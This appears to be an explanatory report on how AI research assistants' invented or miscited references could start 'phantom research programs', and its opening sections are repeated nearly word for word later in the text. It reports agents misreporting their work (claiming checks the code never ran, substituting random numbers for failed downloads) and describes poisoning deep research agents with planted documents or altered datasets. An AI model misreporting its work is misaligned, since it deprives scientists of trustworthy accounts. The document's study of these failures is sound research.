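# The risk that AI research assistants steer scientists toward phantom research programs

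## What a phantom research program is and how an AI assistant could start one

AI research assistants help scientists find earlier work, propose hypotheses, draft papers and grant applications and, in some cases, run whole studies. Nearly all of them are built on large language models, which learn from a huge body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. These models sometimes produce statements that read well but are false. Most of the literature calls this hallucination, though *confabulation* is more accurate. In this report, it mostly means inventing earlier papers or findings.

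A *phantom research program* is a line of research whose justification rests on earlier results that do not exist or do not show what they are cited for. This is a working term, not an established one. Scientists justify new research by pointing to old research. In a grant proposal, they argue that somebody has shown A, that nobody has yet tested B, and that testing B is therefore worth three years of salary. If an AI assistant invented A, that argument has no basis, however well the proposal reads. A hypothesis that turns out wrong is not necessarily a phantom, and neither is a long shot whose proposers acknowledge that it has no prior evidence.

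Most bad citations do not start a phantom research program. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a paper in a dental journal that cited a work of his he did not recognize. The title resembled one of his preprints, but the entry gave the journal as *Nature* and carried an identifier that did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper traced the entry to a chatbot's suggestion and said that it had no effect on the conclusions. The journal corrected the reference and did not retract the paper. A phantom research program can start from a *load-bearing citation*, one without which there would be no reason to do the research.

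### Three kinds of tool

A chat assistant answers questions from its training, or with a web search added. A scientist who asks it for neglected questions in a field gets a list of topics, usually with a reason for each. A literature-search agent, which several companies sell as "deep research", plans a series of searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. Scientists use it a little later, to learn what others have found and whether the idea is new. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, single out the newcomer to a field who wants only a quick answer on whether anyone has already pursued an idea, and this user is also the least likely to notice a wrong answer.

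AI scientist systems automate the most research. Each is a *research agent*, meaning an AI system that searches, reads, analyses and writes over many steps with little human input, and is built to run a study from idea to finished paper. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) compares who does what in each way of working. People generate the ideas in all of them except full automation, where the AI does so and also reviews the literature, designs the experiment and writes the paper. For full automation, the paper lists quality control as "AI (or none)" and accountability as "Unclear". The AI Scientist, an early system of this kind, completed the whole process for under $15 a paper.

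Feng and Liu's scheme probably understates the influence of the simpler tools. When a chatbot proposes five topics and a researcher picks one, the researcher still makes the choice, but the chatbot's list limits the options.

### Why a language model invents references

A model without search cannot look up references. When asked for papers on a topic, it writes surnames, title phrases and journal names that are likely to follow such a request, one fragment at a time, each plausible given the fragments before it. Nothing in this process ensures that the fragments come from the same paper.

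In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a correctly formatted citation to a 2010 article that does not exist. Some of the authors' names came from one real study, the start of the title from another and the journal from a third. The rest of the title and the numbers in the citation were made up. Naddaf and Quill examine a more convincing fake, which a specialist would have little reason to doubt. The supposed first author does work on the subject, the co-authors have published with that person, and the volume number fits the year.

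How much a model gets right about a paper depends on how often the paper appeared in its training data. Niimi checked 100 references by hand and used each paper's citation count as a stand-in for that frequency. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the count, starting at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word. The study covered one model and a small sample, all from computer science, but there is a theoretical reason to expect the pattern.

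Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from a simpler task than writing: telling a valid statement from a plausible false one. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that the model's error rate in writing is bounded from below by its error rate in classifying:

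$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate on the yes-or-no question "is it valid?". $V$ is the set of valid statements, $E$ is the set of plausible false ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is normally small after the first stage of training. For references, the middle term is close to zero because each true author list has very many plausible false variants. So a model that cannot tell real references from fake ones will write fake ones, at about twice the rate at which it misjudges them.

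In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala had already derived a concrete form of the bound for facts that follow no pattern. The error rate should be at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of all birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Who co-wrote an obscure paper is a similar kind of fact.

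All this concerns the first stage of training. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), concludes that hallucination is not inevitable, since a model can avoid error by answering "I don't know". Later training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly doesn't, because developers compare models using tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a blank. Under that rule, guessing never lowers a model's score. Their later paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), makes the same case.

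A model can also get one part of a reference right and another wrong. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models write 108,000 references and found that author names were wrong far more often than titles or years. Every model was less accurate on author names when asked for fifteen references instead of five. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on one model's internal activations to detect errors in each field, such as author or title. Within a field, the classifiers scored 0.81 to 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But a classifier trained to detect false authors was close to useless on false titles, so there seems to be no single internal signal for fabrication.

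### How often it happens without search

The newest large study is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked models from eight developers to supply it without web access. The newest model came out in May 2026. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

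Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the answers it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Only one other model declined often. The models also made errors when citing real papers, typically listing the right first author followed by invented co-authors. No model got every field right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

These rates come from a hard test. Fifty of the 69 passages were published with a fabricated reference, so some may contain claims that no good source supports, and the prompt required a complete entry. Older figures are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%.

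Topaz and colleagues also compared the new fabrications with the ones that had appeared in print and found that models rarely repeated a known fake, making up a different one instead. If that holds generally, two scientists who ask about the same subject will seldom get the same phantom paper, at least until one of the phantoms appears in print.

Fabrication rates also depend on what a scientist asks for. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models and found overall fabrication rates from 11.4% to 56.8%. Every model's rate was higher when the request was for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Together with Niimi's result, this is a problem for anyone choosing a research topic, because new programs tend to grow out of recent papers that few people have cited yet, and models recall those papers worst.

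### What search changes and what it leaves

Retrieval means that the software searches a database or the web before it writes, with the results in front of it. The model can then copy a title instead of reconstructing one. Hell and colleagues gave tools with web search the same literature-review task for eight physics projects, and later repeated one project with a 2026 model. They checked every reference that the human experts had not also found:

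| Tool | References checked | Invented | Real, with wrong details | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (2025) | 196 | 1 | 149 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 306 | 21 | 228 | 57 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (2025) | 139 | 0 | 31 | 108 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 (2026, one project) | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The last row rests on only forty references from one project, but its direction agrees with what others have found for web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted an address as hallucinated if it did not open and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of it. Models mostly from 2024 and 2025 hallucinated 3% to 13% of the addresses they cited. The two deep research agents together did worse than the plain search models (10.7% against 4.8%), though Google's agent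 accounted for most of that. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used the same categories, but included real user logs and newer models, and found that 1% to 2% of addresses were hallucinated.

*GhostCite* (2026), however, tested 13 models, found that between 14% and 95% of their citations were invalid, and found no consistent benefit from online search. The most likely explanation is that a model with access to search may not use what it finds. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of agents on financial research, recorded how models got the address of each page they tried to open. For Claude Fable 5, 26.7% of the attempts went to sites that had not appeared in any earlier search, and addresses recalled from memory failed more often than those found by searching. Hell and colleagues attribute their own good result to the combination of the model and its tools. I would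 not be surprised if a good current agent had a rate of invalid citations near zero, or if a chatbot answering from memory had a much higher one.

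## What a phantom research program is and how an AI assistant could start one

AI research assistants are programs that help scientists find earlier work, propose hypotheses, draft papers and grant applications and, in some cases, run whole studies. Nearly all of them use large language models, which learn from a huge body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. These models sometimes produce fluent but false statements. Most of the literature calls this hallucination, though *confabulation* is more accurate. Here it mostly means citing papers that nobody wrote or findings that nobody reported.

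A *phantom research program* is a line of research whose justification rests on earlier results that do not exist or do not say what the proposal claims. Scientists justify new research by pointing to old research. A grant proposal might argue that somebody has shown A, that nobody has yet tested B, and that B is therefore worth three years of salary. If an AI assistant made up A, that argument has no basis. "Phantom research program" is a working term, and it is fairly narrow. A program is not a phantom just because its hypothesis turns out to be wrong. The term also excludes long shots whose proposers admit that they have no prior evidence.

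Most bad citations do not start a phantom research program. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a dental journal citing a paper under his name that he did not recognize. The title resembled one of his preprints, but the entry gave the journal as *Nature* and included an identifier that did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper traced the entry to a chatbot's suggestion and said that it had no effect on the conclusions. The journal corrected the reference and did not retract the paper. A phantom research program could start from a *load-bearing citation*, one without which there would be no reason to do the research.

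### Three kinds of tool

A chat assistant answers questions from what its model learned in training, sometimes with a web search added. A scientist who asks it for neglected questions in a field gets a list of topics, usually with a reason for each. A literature-search agent, which several companies sell as "deep research", plans a series of searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. The scientist uses it a little later, to find out what others have found and whether the idea is new. The user least likely to notice a wrong answer is a newcomer to the field who wants only a quick answer on whether anyone has already pursued an idea, a case that Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) single out in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*.

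An AI scientist system automates the most work. It is a *research agent* (an AI system that searches, reads, analyses and writes over many steps with little human input) built to run a study from idea to finished paper. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) compare who does what in each way of working. People generate the ideas in all of them except full automation, where the AI does so and also reviews the literature, designs the experiment and writes the paper. For full automation, they list quality control as "AI (or none)" and accountability as "Unclear". The AI Scientist, an early example of such a system, completed the whole process for under $15 a paper.

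Feng and Liu's scheme probably understates the influence of the simpler tools. A researcher who picks one of five topics that a chatbot proposed still makes the choice, but only among the chatbot's options.

### Why a language model invents references

When asked for papers on a topic, a model without search generates references instead of looking them up. It writes likely surnames, title phrases and journal names a fragment at a time, each plausible given the fragments before it. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the fragments come from the same paper.

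In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a perfectly formatted citation to a 2010 article that does not exist. Some of the authors' names came from one real study, the start of the title from another and the journal from a third. The model made up the rest. Naddaf and Quill analyze a more convincing fake, which a specialist would have little reason to doubt because the supposed first author does work on the subject, the co-authors have published with that person, and the volume number fits the year.

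How much a model gets right about a paper depends on how often the paper appeared in its training data. Niimi checked 100 references by hand, using each paper's citation count as a stand-in for that frequency. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the count, with a turning point at around 90 citations. Beyond about 1,200, the model reproduced records almost word for word. The study tested only one model on a small sample, all from computer science, but there is a theoretical reason to expect the pattern.

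Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from a simpler task than writing: telling a valid statement from a plausible false one. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that errors in classifying set a floor under errors in writing:

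$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of false output and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate on the yes-or-no question "is it valid?". $V$ is the set of valid statements, $E$ is the set of plausible false ones, and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration that is normally small after the first stage of training. For references, the middle term nearly vanishes because every true author list has countless plausible false alternatives. So a model that cannot tell real references from fakes will write fakes, at a rate at least about twice its error rate in judging them.

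Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) introduced a concrete form of the bound for facts that follow no pattern. The error rate should be at least the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays occur exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. An obscure paper's co-authors are facts of much the same kind.

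All this concerns the first stage of training. A model that answers "I don't know" makes no error, so OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), concludes that hallucination is not inevitable. Later training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly fails to because of the tests developers use to compare models. These tests give one point for a right answer and none for a blank, so a guess never lowers a model's score. The version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), makes the same argument.

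A model can also get one part of a reference wrong and another right. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models write 108,000 references. The models got author names wrong far more often than titles or years, and every model was less accurate on authors when asked for fifteen references instead of five. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on one model's internal activations to detect errors in each field. Each classifier worked well on its own field, scoring 0.81 to 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But a classifier trained to spot false authors was nearly useless on false titles, so there seems to be no single internal signal that marks invented details.

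### How often it happens without search

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large measurement of how reliably models supply references. The researchers took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models, the latest released in May 2026, to supply it without web access. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models from 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

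Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the answers it did give, 21.3% were fabrications. Only one other model declined more than occasionally. The models also made errors in citing real papers, typically giving the right first author followed by invented co-authors. No model got every field right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

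These rates come from a hard test. The prompt demanded a complete entry, and 50 of the 69 passages had carried a fabricated reference in print, so some may make claims for which no good source exists. Topaz and colleagues also compared the new fabrications with the printed ones and found little resemblance, because the models rarely repeated a known fake and usually made up a different one. If that holds generally, two scientists who ask about the same subject will seldom get the same phantom paper, at least until one of the phantoms becomes easy to find online.

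How often models fabricate citations also depends on what a scientist asks for. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models and found overall fabrication rates from 11.4% to 56.8%. (Naser also cites a 2023 count by Walters and Wilder, which found 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4.) All ten models fabricated more when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Together with Niimi's result, this is a problem for anyone choosing a research topic, because new programs tend to grow out of recent papers that few people have cited yet, and models recall those papers worst.

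### What search changes and what it leaves

Retrieval means that the software searches a database or the web before it writes, with the results in front of it. The model can then copy a title instead of reconstructing one. Hell and colleagues gave tools with web search the same literature-review task for eight physics projects, and later repeated one project with a 2026 model. They checked every reference that the human experts had not also found:

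| Tool | References checked | Invented | Real, with wrong details | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (2025) | 196 | 1 | 149 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 306 | 21 | 228 | 57 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (2025) | 139 | 0 | 31 | 108 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 (2026, one project) | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The last row is based on only forty references from one project, but its direction agrees with counts of invented web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) called an address hallucinated if it did not open and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of it from any date. They compared ten systems using models from 2024 and 2025, and found that 3% to 13% of cited addresses were hallucinated. The combined rate was higher for the two deep research agents than for the plain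 search models, 10.7% against 4.8%, though Google's agent accounted for most of that. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) built on the same categories, but included real user logs and newer models, and put the share at 1% to 2%.

*GhostCite* (2026), however, found no consistent benefit from online search when it tested 13 models, whose rates of invalid citations ranged from 14% to 95%. This is probably because models with access to search do not always use what they find. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of agents on financial research, 26.7% of Claude Fable 5's attempts to open a page went to sites that had not appeared in any earlier search. Addresses recalled from memory also failed more often than those found by searching. An invalid-citation rate near zero is therefore plausible for a good current agent, as is a much higher rate for a chatbot answering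 from memory.

Search does less to ensure that an assistant's claims match its sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that at least 15% to 20% of the claims in the answers had no support in any page the software had retrieved, and that those claims scored lowest for accuracy. Agents can also misreport their own work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent whose report received full marks from an automatic grader despite making two false claims. The report included a cross-check of 30 and 14 coded items from two historical texts, but the code contained no such check. It also claimed that the agent had coded both texts "in full", although the downloads had broken off partway.

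### Four errors

A *fabricated reference* cites a work that does not exist, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. It is the easiest of the four to catch because an *existence check* is enough. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) does this by extracting the reference list, splitting each entry into its fields and looking for the title in bibliographic databases.

A *miscitation* cites a real work that does not support the claim. People made this error long before language models, but software may add a cruder form of it. *BizSage* (2026), which audits several AI research systems, counted only five invented references from one of them, but about 40% of that system's real references came from unrelated fields. Those references all pass an existence check, so finding them takes a *support check*, in which a person or program compares the source with the claim.

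A new program can also rely on a real source whose result is false because of fraud, error or deliberate planting. The paper exists and says what the citation claims, so it passes both checks. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted misleading documents and found that deep research agents can adopt their false conclusions. Scientists can guard against this with *provenance*, the record of where a claim, number or dataset came from and what people have done to it since.

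*False novelty* is presenting an idea as new when someone has already published, tried or refuted it. Checking the citations does not reveal the error, because the relevant paper is missing from the list. Each of the tools from 2025 that Hell and colleagues tested missed at least 176 of the 194 references that experts had chosen. This somewhat overstates the gap, because a paper counted as a match only if the tool and the experts also put it in the same category, and because the experts missed many relevant papers themselves. But the tools stayed close to the keywords of the question, and such a search tends to miss an earlier failure described under another name.

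### From suggestion to funded project: an invented example

The following case is invented. The lab, the papers and the results do not exist.

A postdoctoral researcher works in a lab that studies how zebrafish regrow their tail fins. She asks a chat assistant, with search turned off, for neglected research ideas. One of its suggestions is that gentle vibration speeds regrowth by a third, and it cites a 2023 paper by a scientist whose name she knows. The paper does not exist, and the suggestion depends on it. She could find this out in a minute by searching for the title, but the familiar name makes her less likely to check.

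Next she asks a deep research agent to review the evidence that vibration speeds fin regrowth. The agent does not find the 2023 paper, but the claim is in her question, so the report repeats it and miscites a real study of bone cells in a dish as support. The report also relies on a false result from a real paper, a small tadpole experiment whose authors later withdrew it over mislabelled controls. She or her supervisor could catch both errors by opening the two papers and checking whether either had been withdrawn. Her argument would now look just as sound without the invented reference, so checking that her sources exist no longer protects her.

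She asks whether anyone has tried this in zebrafish, and the agent finds nothing. It missed a 2011 doctoral thesis that tried it under the name "acoustic stimulation" and saw no effect, so the project now has false novelty as well. A colleague who works on hearing in fish would have known about the thesis.

The tool used to draft the grant proposal changes "may speed regrowth" to "speeds regrowth". The funder's software confirms that the cited works exist. The reviewers judge whether the plan is feasible and the question is interesting, and both are true. A reviewer who knew the thesis or read the bone-cell study could still stop the proposal, but none does, and the lab gets three years of money.

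In the experiments, the fins grow at their usual pace, which should be enough for her to drop the idea. But she has no original protocol to compare with, so she wonders whether she used the wrong frequency and tries twenty combinations of frequency and duration. If each test has the usual 5% chance of a false positive, and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one looks like an effect is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A statistician in the group could catch this, or she could catch it herself by repeating the test at the one setting that seemed to work.

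One setting seems to work, so she publishes it, with the 2023 paper back in her reference list. Moderators and editors could notice the non-existent citation, but they often do not. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of real papers, estimated that 78.8% of non-existent citations get past the moderators of the preprint server arXiv, and that 85.3% of those in a set of biology preprints survive into the journal version. Later authors cite her article. The next scientist who asks an assistant about vibration and fins gets a real journal article that reports the effect, and the error can now persist until another lab tries to repeat the result.

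## Four views of how serious the risk is

The invented zebrafish project continued as long as it did because several people in a row missed something. Researchers who study AI errors disagree about how often that would happen in real research and which kind of error is most dangerous. Some think invented references are mostly clutter. Others fear these references are contaminating the scientific record that later scientists and models will use. A third group worries more about assistants misreporting real sources and about false data that they treat as true. Many people who build AI scientist systems see the problem as an engineering fault that better record-keeping can remove.

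### Mostly clutter

David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, give a careful account of when an invented reference matters. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026), they start from the legal question of whether such a reference can count as misconduct under US federal rules. Those rules define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Inventing a reference doesn't involve copying anyone's words or altering an existing record, so it could only be fabrication, which means making up data or results. The answer therefore depends on whether a reference can ever be data.

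Resnik and Hosseini argue that an invented reference usually doesn't count as fabricated data. A US government definition limits research data to material "necessary to validate research findings", and most references only give credit, supply background, or justify a method, so the findings would stand without them. They make exceptions for review articles and for bibliometric studies, which measure patterns in the literature itself. Suppose a review of a drug's side effects reports that five out of 100 articles mention a certain reaction, and none of the five exists. Those articles were part of the review's data, so an author who let a chatbot invent them has fabricated data. To prove misconduct, an institution must also show that the author was at least reckless. Resnik and Hosseini think an author meets that standard by using a tool known for inventing references and not checking its output.

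Resnik and Hosseini warn that invented citations can lead researchers "down blind alleys" and waste scarce resources, even if most references aren't data. Hosseini used this distinction to criticize a well-known audit, a letter to *The Lancet* in which a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University counted fabricated references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Hosseini called the analysis "simplistic" because it did not separate references that function as data from those that matter less.

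The rest of the case for this view is an inference from how scientists work, which neither Resnik nor Hosseini argues. To continue someone's experiment, a scientist needs details from the paper, such as the dose, the strain of animal and the size of the effect, and a made-up title contains none of these. The more a project depends on a paper, the sooner somebody will try to open it. So people should catch most of the fake references that a project depends on early, and the ones that get published should mostly be references that nobody needed for their work.

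This is a good argument, but it has gaps. Resnik and Hosseini's test applies to finished papers. A background reference in a paper's introduction is not data in their sense, yet the same reference in a grant proposal may be the only reason to fund the work. In the zebrafish case, the non-existent 2023 paper started the whole project, but it would count as incidental when it reappeared in the published article because the lab really did measure the fins. One commenter under the Retraction Watch article offers a more useful test for this purpose, counting a reference that justifies the hypothesis as part of a paper's backbone. A scientist can also use a claim without seeing the paper, since a chatbot that has invented a title can invent a dose and an effect size too if the scientist asks.

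### A contaminated record

People who fear contamination start from the premise that scientific progress rests on earlier work. Cohen and Yagel (2026) make this point to medical authors in *Did you cite your sources?* and conclude that a hallucinated reference casts doubt on the basis of the paper that cites it. Guillaume Cabanac, who found the fake citation to his own work in a dental journal, told Naddaf and Quill that a paper with such citations is "like a plane flying with inexistent bolts".

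Zhao and colleagues object to treating the problem as individual carelessness that journals can handle one manuscript at a time. Their audit found invented references spread thinly across many papers, with few papers containing a lot of them. An editor who finds 18 fakes among 30 references knows what to do, but it is much less clear how anyone should respond to thousands of otherwise ordinary papers with one fake each.

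They expect the damage to compound in two ways. First, authors and automated tools copy references from earlier papers, so an invented one can spread without anyone having read it. As it spreads, it begins to look real, because Google Scholar also lists works found only in other papers' references. This could eventually weaken checks on whether a cited work exists. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. This sensibly avoids flagging obscure but genuine works, but it would also let through any fake that enough people had copied. Second, language models are trained on the same open-access papers, so future models could absorb today's inventions as facts.

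Topaz adds that better models would slow the arrival of new fakes, but he told Retraction Watch that the existing contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better". In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), he says that someone who develops clinical guidelines has "no way of knowing" that the evidence does not exist. Taken literally, this is too strong, since anyone can search for a title. It is a fairer description of a guideline writer who relies on a systematic review and never looks at the individual studies behind it.

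Copying is the more plausible of the two routes for now. Niimi found that a model recalls little-cited papers poorly, so an invented paper would probably need to become quite widely cited before models learned it from training, whereas a search tool can find it from a single entry. But a fake that fifty papers mention in passing may do no more than clutter the literature. It starts a phantom research program only when somebody chooses a research question because of it.

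### Real sources, false claims

Hosseini, who criticized the *Lancet* audit, called invented references "low-hanging fruit" and said the "bigger and more important problem" is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete without being wholly invented. He thinks researchers are far from being able even to detect these. He therefore partly shares two views, that invented references are a minor matter and that the larger danger is elsewhere.

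Resnik and Hosseini illustrate the difference with Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. An author who dates the book to 1963 instead of 1962 has made a small mistake, and readers will still find the book. An author who cites a book by Kuhn on the ethics of science has cited something that does not exist, which a search will reveal. An author can also get every detail of the real book right but cite it for the claim that ethical standards are important for scientific progress. Kuhn does not make that claim in the book, and checking that the book exists cannot reveal the miscitation.

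Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis that found inaccuracies in almost 17% of quotations in medical publications. Zhao and colleagues, whose audit covers only invented titles, concede that miscitation is more common and harder to detect. They also think the gap between what checking software can catch and what language models can produce is "probably widening".

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University also worry about tampered evidence. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) describe what could happen if someone alters a public dataset and uploads the altered copy. An honest scientist's research agent may find the copy, analyze it competently and report a false result, which the scientist then publishes in good faith. Whoever altered the data can then point to an apparently independent finding. This requires no invented reference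 and no access to the scientist's computer. Their experiments also led them to doubt that retrieving more evidence protects an agent, since the agent may come to distrust the genuine dataset.

An AI scientist system can also produce a false result without fabricating anything. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) point out in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that such a system can run many experiments and write up the one with the best score. Every reference may be sound and the number may come from code that really ran, but readers cannot see the discarded runs. The researchers therefore want journals to require the logs and code of AI-generated research along with the paper. Kasirzadeh ended the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* by telling developers not to think that "rigor is optional".

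For phantom research programs, the case for this view rests mainly on how long an error goes undetected. A scientist who starts from an invented paper finds out when they try to open it. If the paper is real but misdescribed, they find familiar authors and an abstract on the right subject, and have to read the results closely to notice anything wrong. If the data have been altered, they can read everything carefully and still be misled.

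One objection to this view is that scientists have always misquoted one another and trusted bad data, and most fields have coped. To argue that AI makes things worse, people who hold the view need to show that it either causes more errors or leaves fewer chances to notice them. The second seems easier to argue, because when an agent reads the sources for a scientist, the person most likely to find a result odd may never see it.

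### A fault that engineers can fix

Many builders of AI scientist systems treat an invented reference like any other bug and respond by looking for the cause and adding a rule. For example, *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on agents for the Earth sciences, reports that in one literature-review session, 7 of the 21 article identifiers an agent cited had never appeared in its search results. Some had formatting errors typical of recall from training. The developers now use software to compare every identifier in the output with what the agent retrieved. They had also caught agents using random numbers in place of a climate model's output after a failed download, so a checker now stops any run in which it finds that pattern. A tool that cannot reach its data must report the failure and may not substitute anything.

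Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, a paper from Google, argue that errors spread through an automated study because each stage takes the previous stage's output as given. A misread paper shapes the hypothesis, the hypothesis determines the experiment, and the manuscript looks coherent because every stage shares the same error. They attribute the various failures to one cause, that nobody had designed such systems to trace claims back to evidence. Their remedy, Chain-of-Evidence, requires a recorded source for every claim. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, stress that the software should record the source when it makes the claim instead of looking for support later.

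Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) introduces the term *claim drift* for an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system has accepted and the evidence credited to that claim. For instance, a system may plan to add a component to an existing model but replace the model when writing the code. The resulting score then doesn't measure the effect of the planned addition. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes separate audit agents that search a study's recorded history for errors. The system in *AutoResearch* (2026) accepts a claim only after independent verification of the recorded evidence. It also treats a well-supported negative result as a valid outcome, which would have helped the zebrafish researcher.

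Another argument is that assistants can find useful papers that scientists would miss. *Kosmos* (2025), which presents an AI scientist for data analysis, reports that the system reads 1,500 papers in an average run. Few scientists would read that many for one question, and some of the papers they skip will contain what they need. An assistant that had found the 2011 thesis would have saved the zebrafish lab three years, which would make up for many afternoons lost to references that don't exist. On this view, an assistant should be compared with a scientist working without one, who also misses and misquotes papers.

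This argument is persuasive up to a point, but a traceable claim can still be wrong. Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* says that users can trace every conclusion to lines of code or passages in the literature, which makes the reports "fully auditable". Yet independent scientists judged only 79.4% of the statements in those reports accurate. A good record makes the inaccurate statements easier to find, provided that somebody looks. Some claims, such as qualitative observations, also need expert judgment that is hard to automate, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge.

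### Where the views are compatible

Most of the people named here hold more than one of these views. Topaz worries about contamination, but agrees with Resnik that the right response to a fake reference depends on its role in the paper. For papers with one or two incidental fakes, he thinks correction may be more proportionate than retraction. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, would retract all such papers, partly so that other authors take more care. Topaz's team also proposes an engineering remedy. Its *Lancet* letter recommends that publishers verify references automatically before peer review, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

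Kasirzadeh and Shah tested checks on the provenance of data and found that they help. Review articles connect the first two views, because Resnik and Hosseini think references in them can be data, and Topaz's team found fabrication more common in them than in other papers. One could consistently believe that most invented references are harmless, that the exceptions accumulate, that miscitation does more damage than either, and that better records would reduce all of this damage.

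### Where they part

The remaining disagreements are largely about facts, such as how many invented references get into the literature. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells reference-checking software, told Naddaf and Quill that it flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch a large share. Zhao and colleagues estimated that most of the invented references in a set of biology preprints remained in the journal versions. Both could be right, because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that journals later published, so they could not count fakes in rejected manuscripts. The audits' methods are also in dispute. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, which is known for its systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* letter gave too little detail about how its AI-assisted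 system worked.

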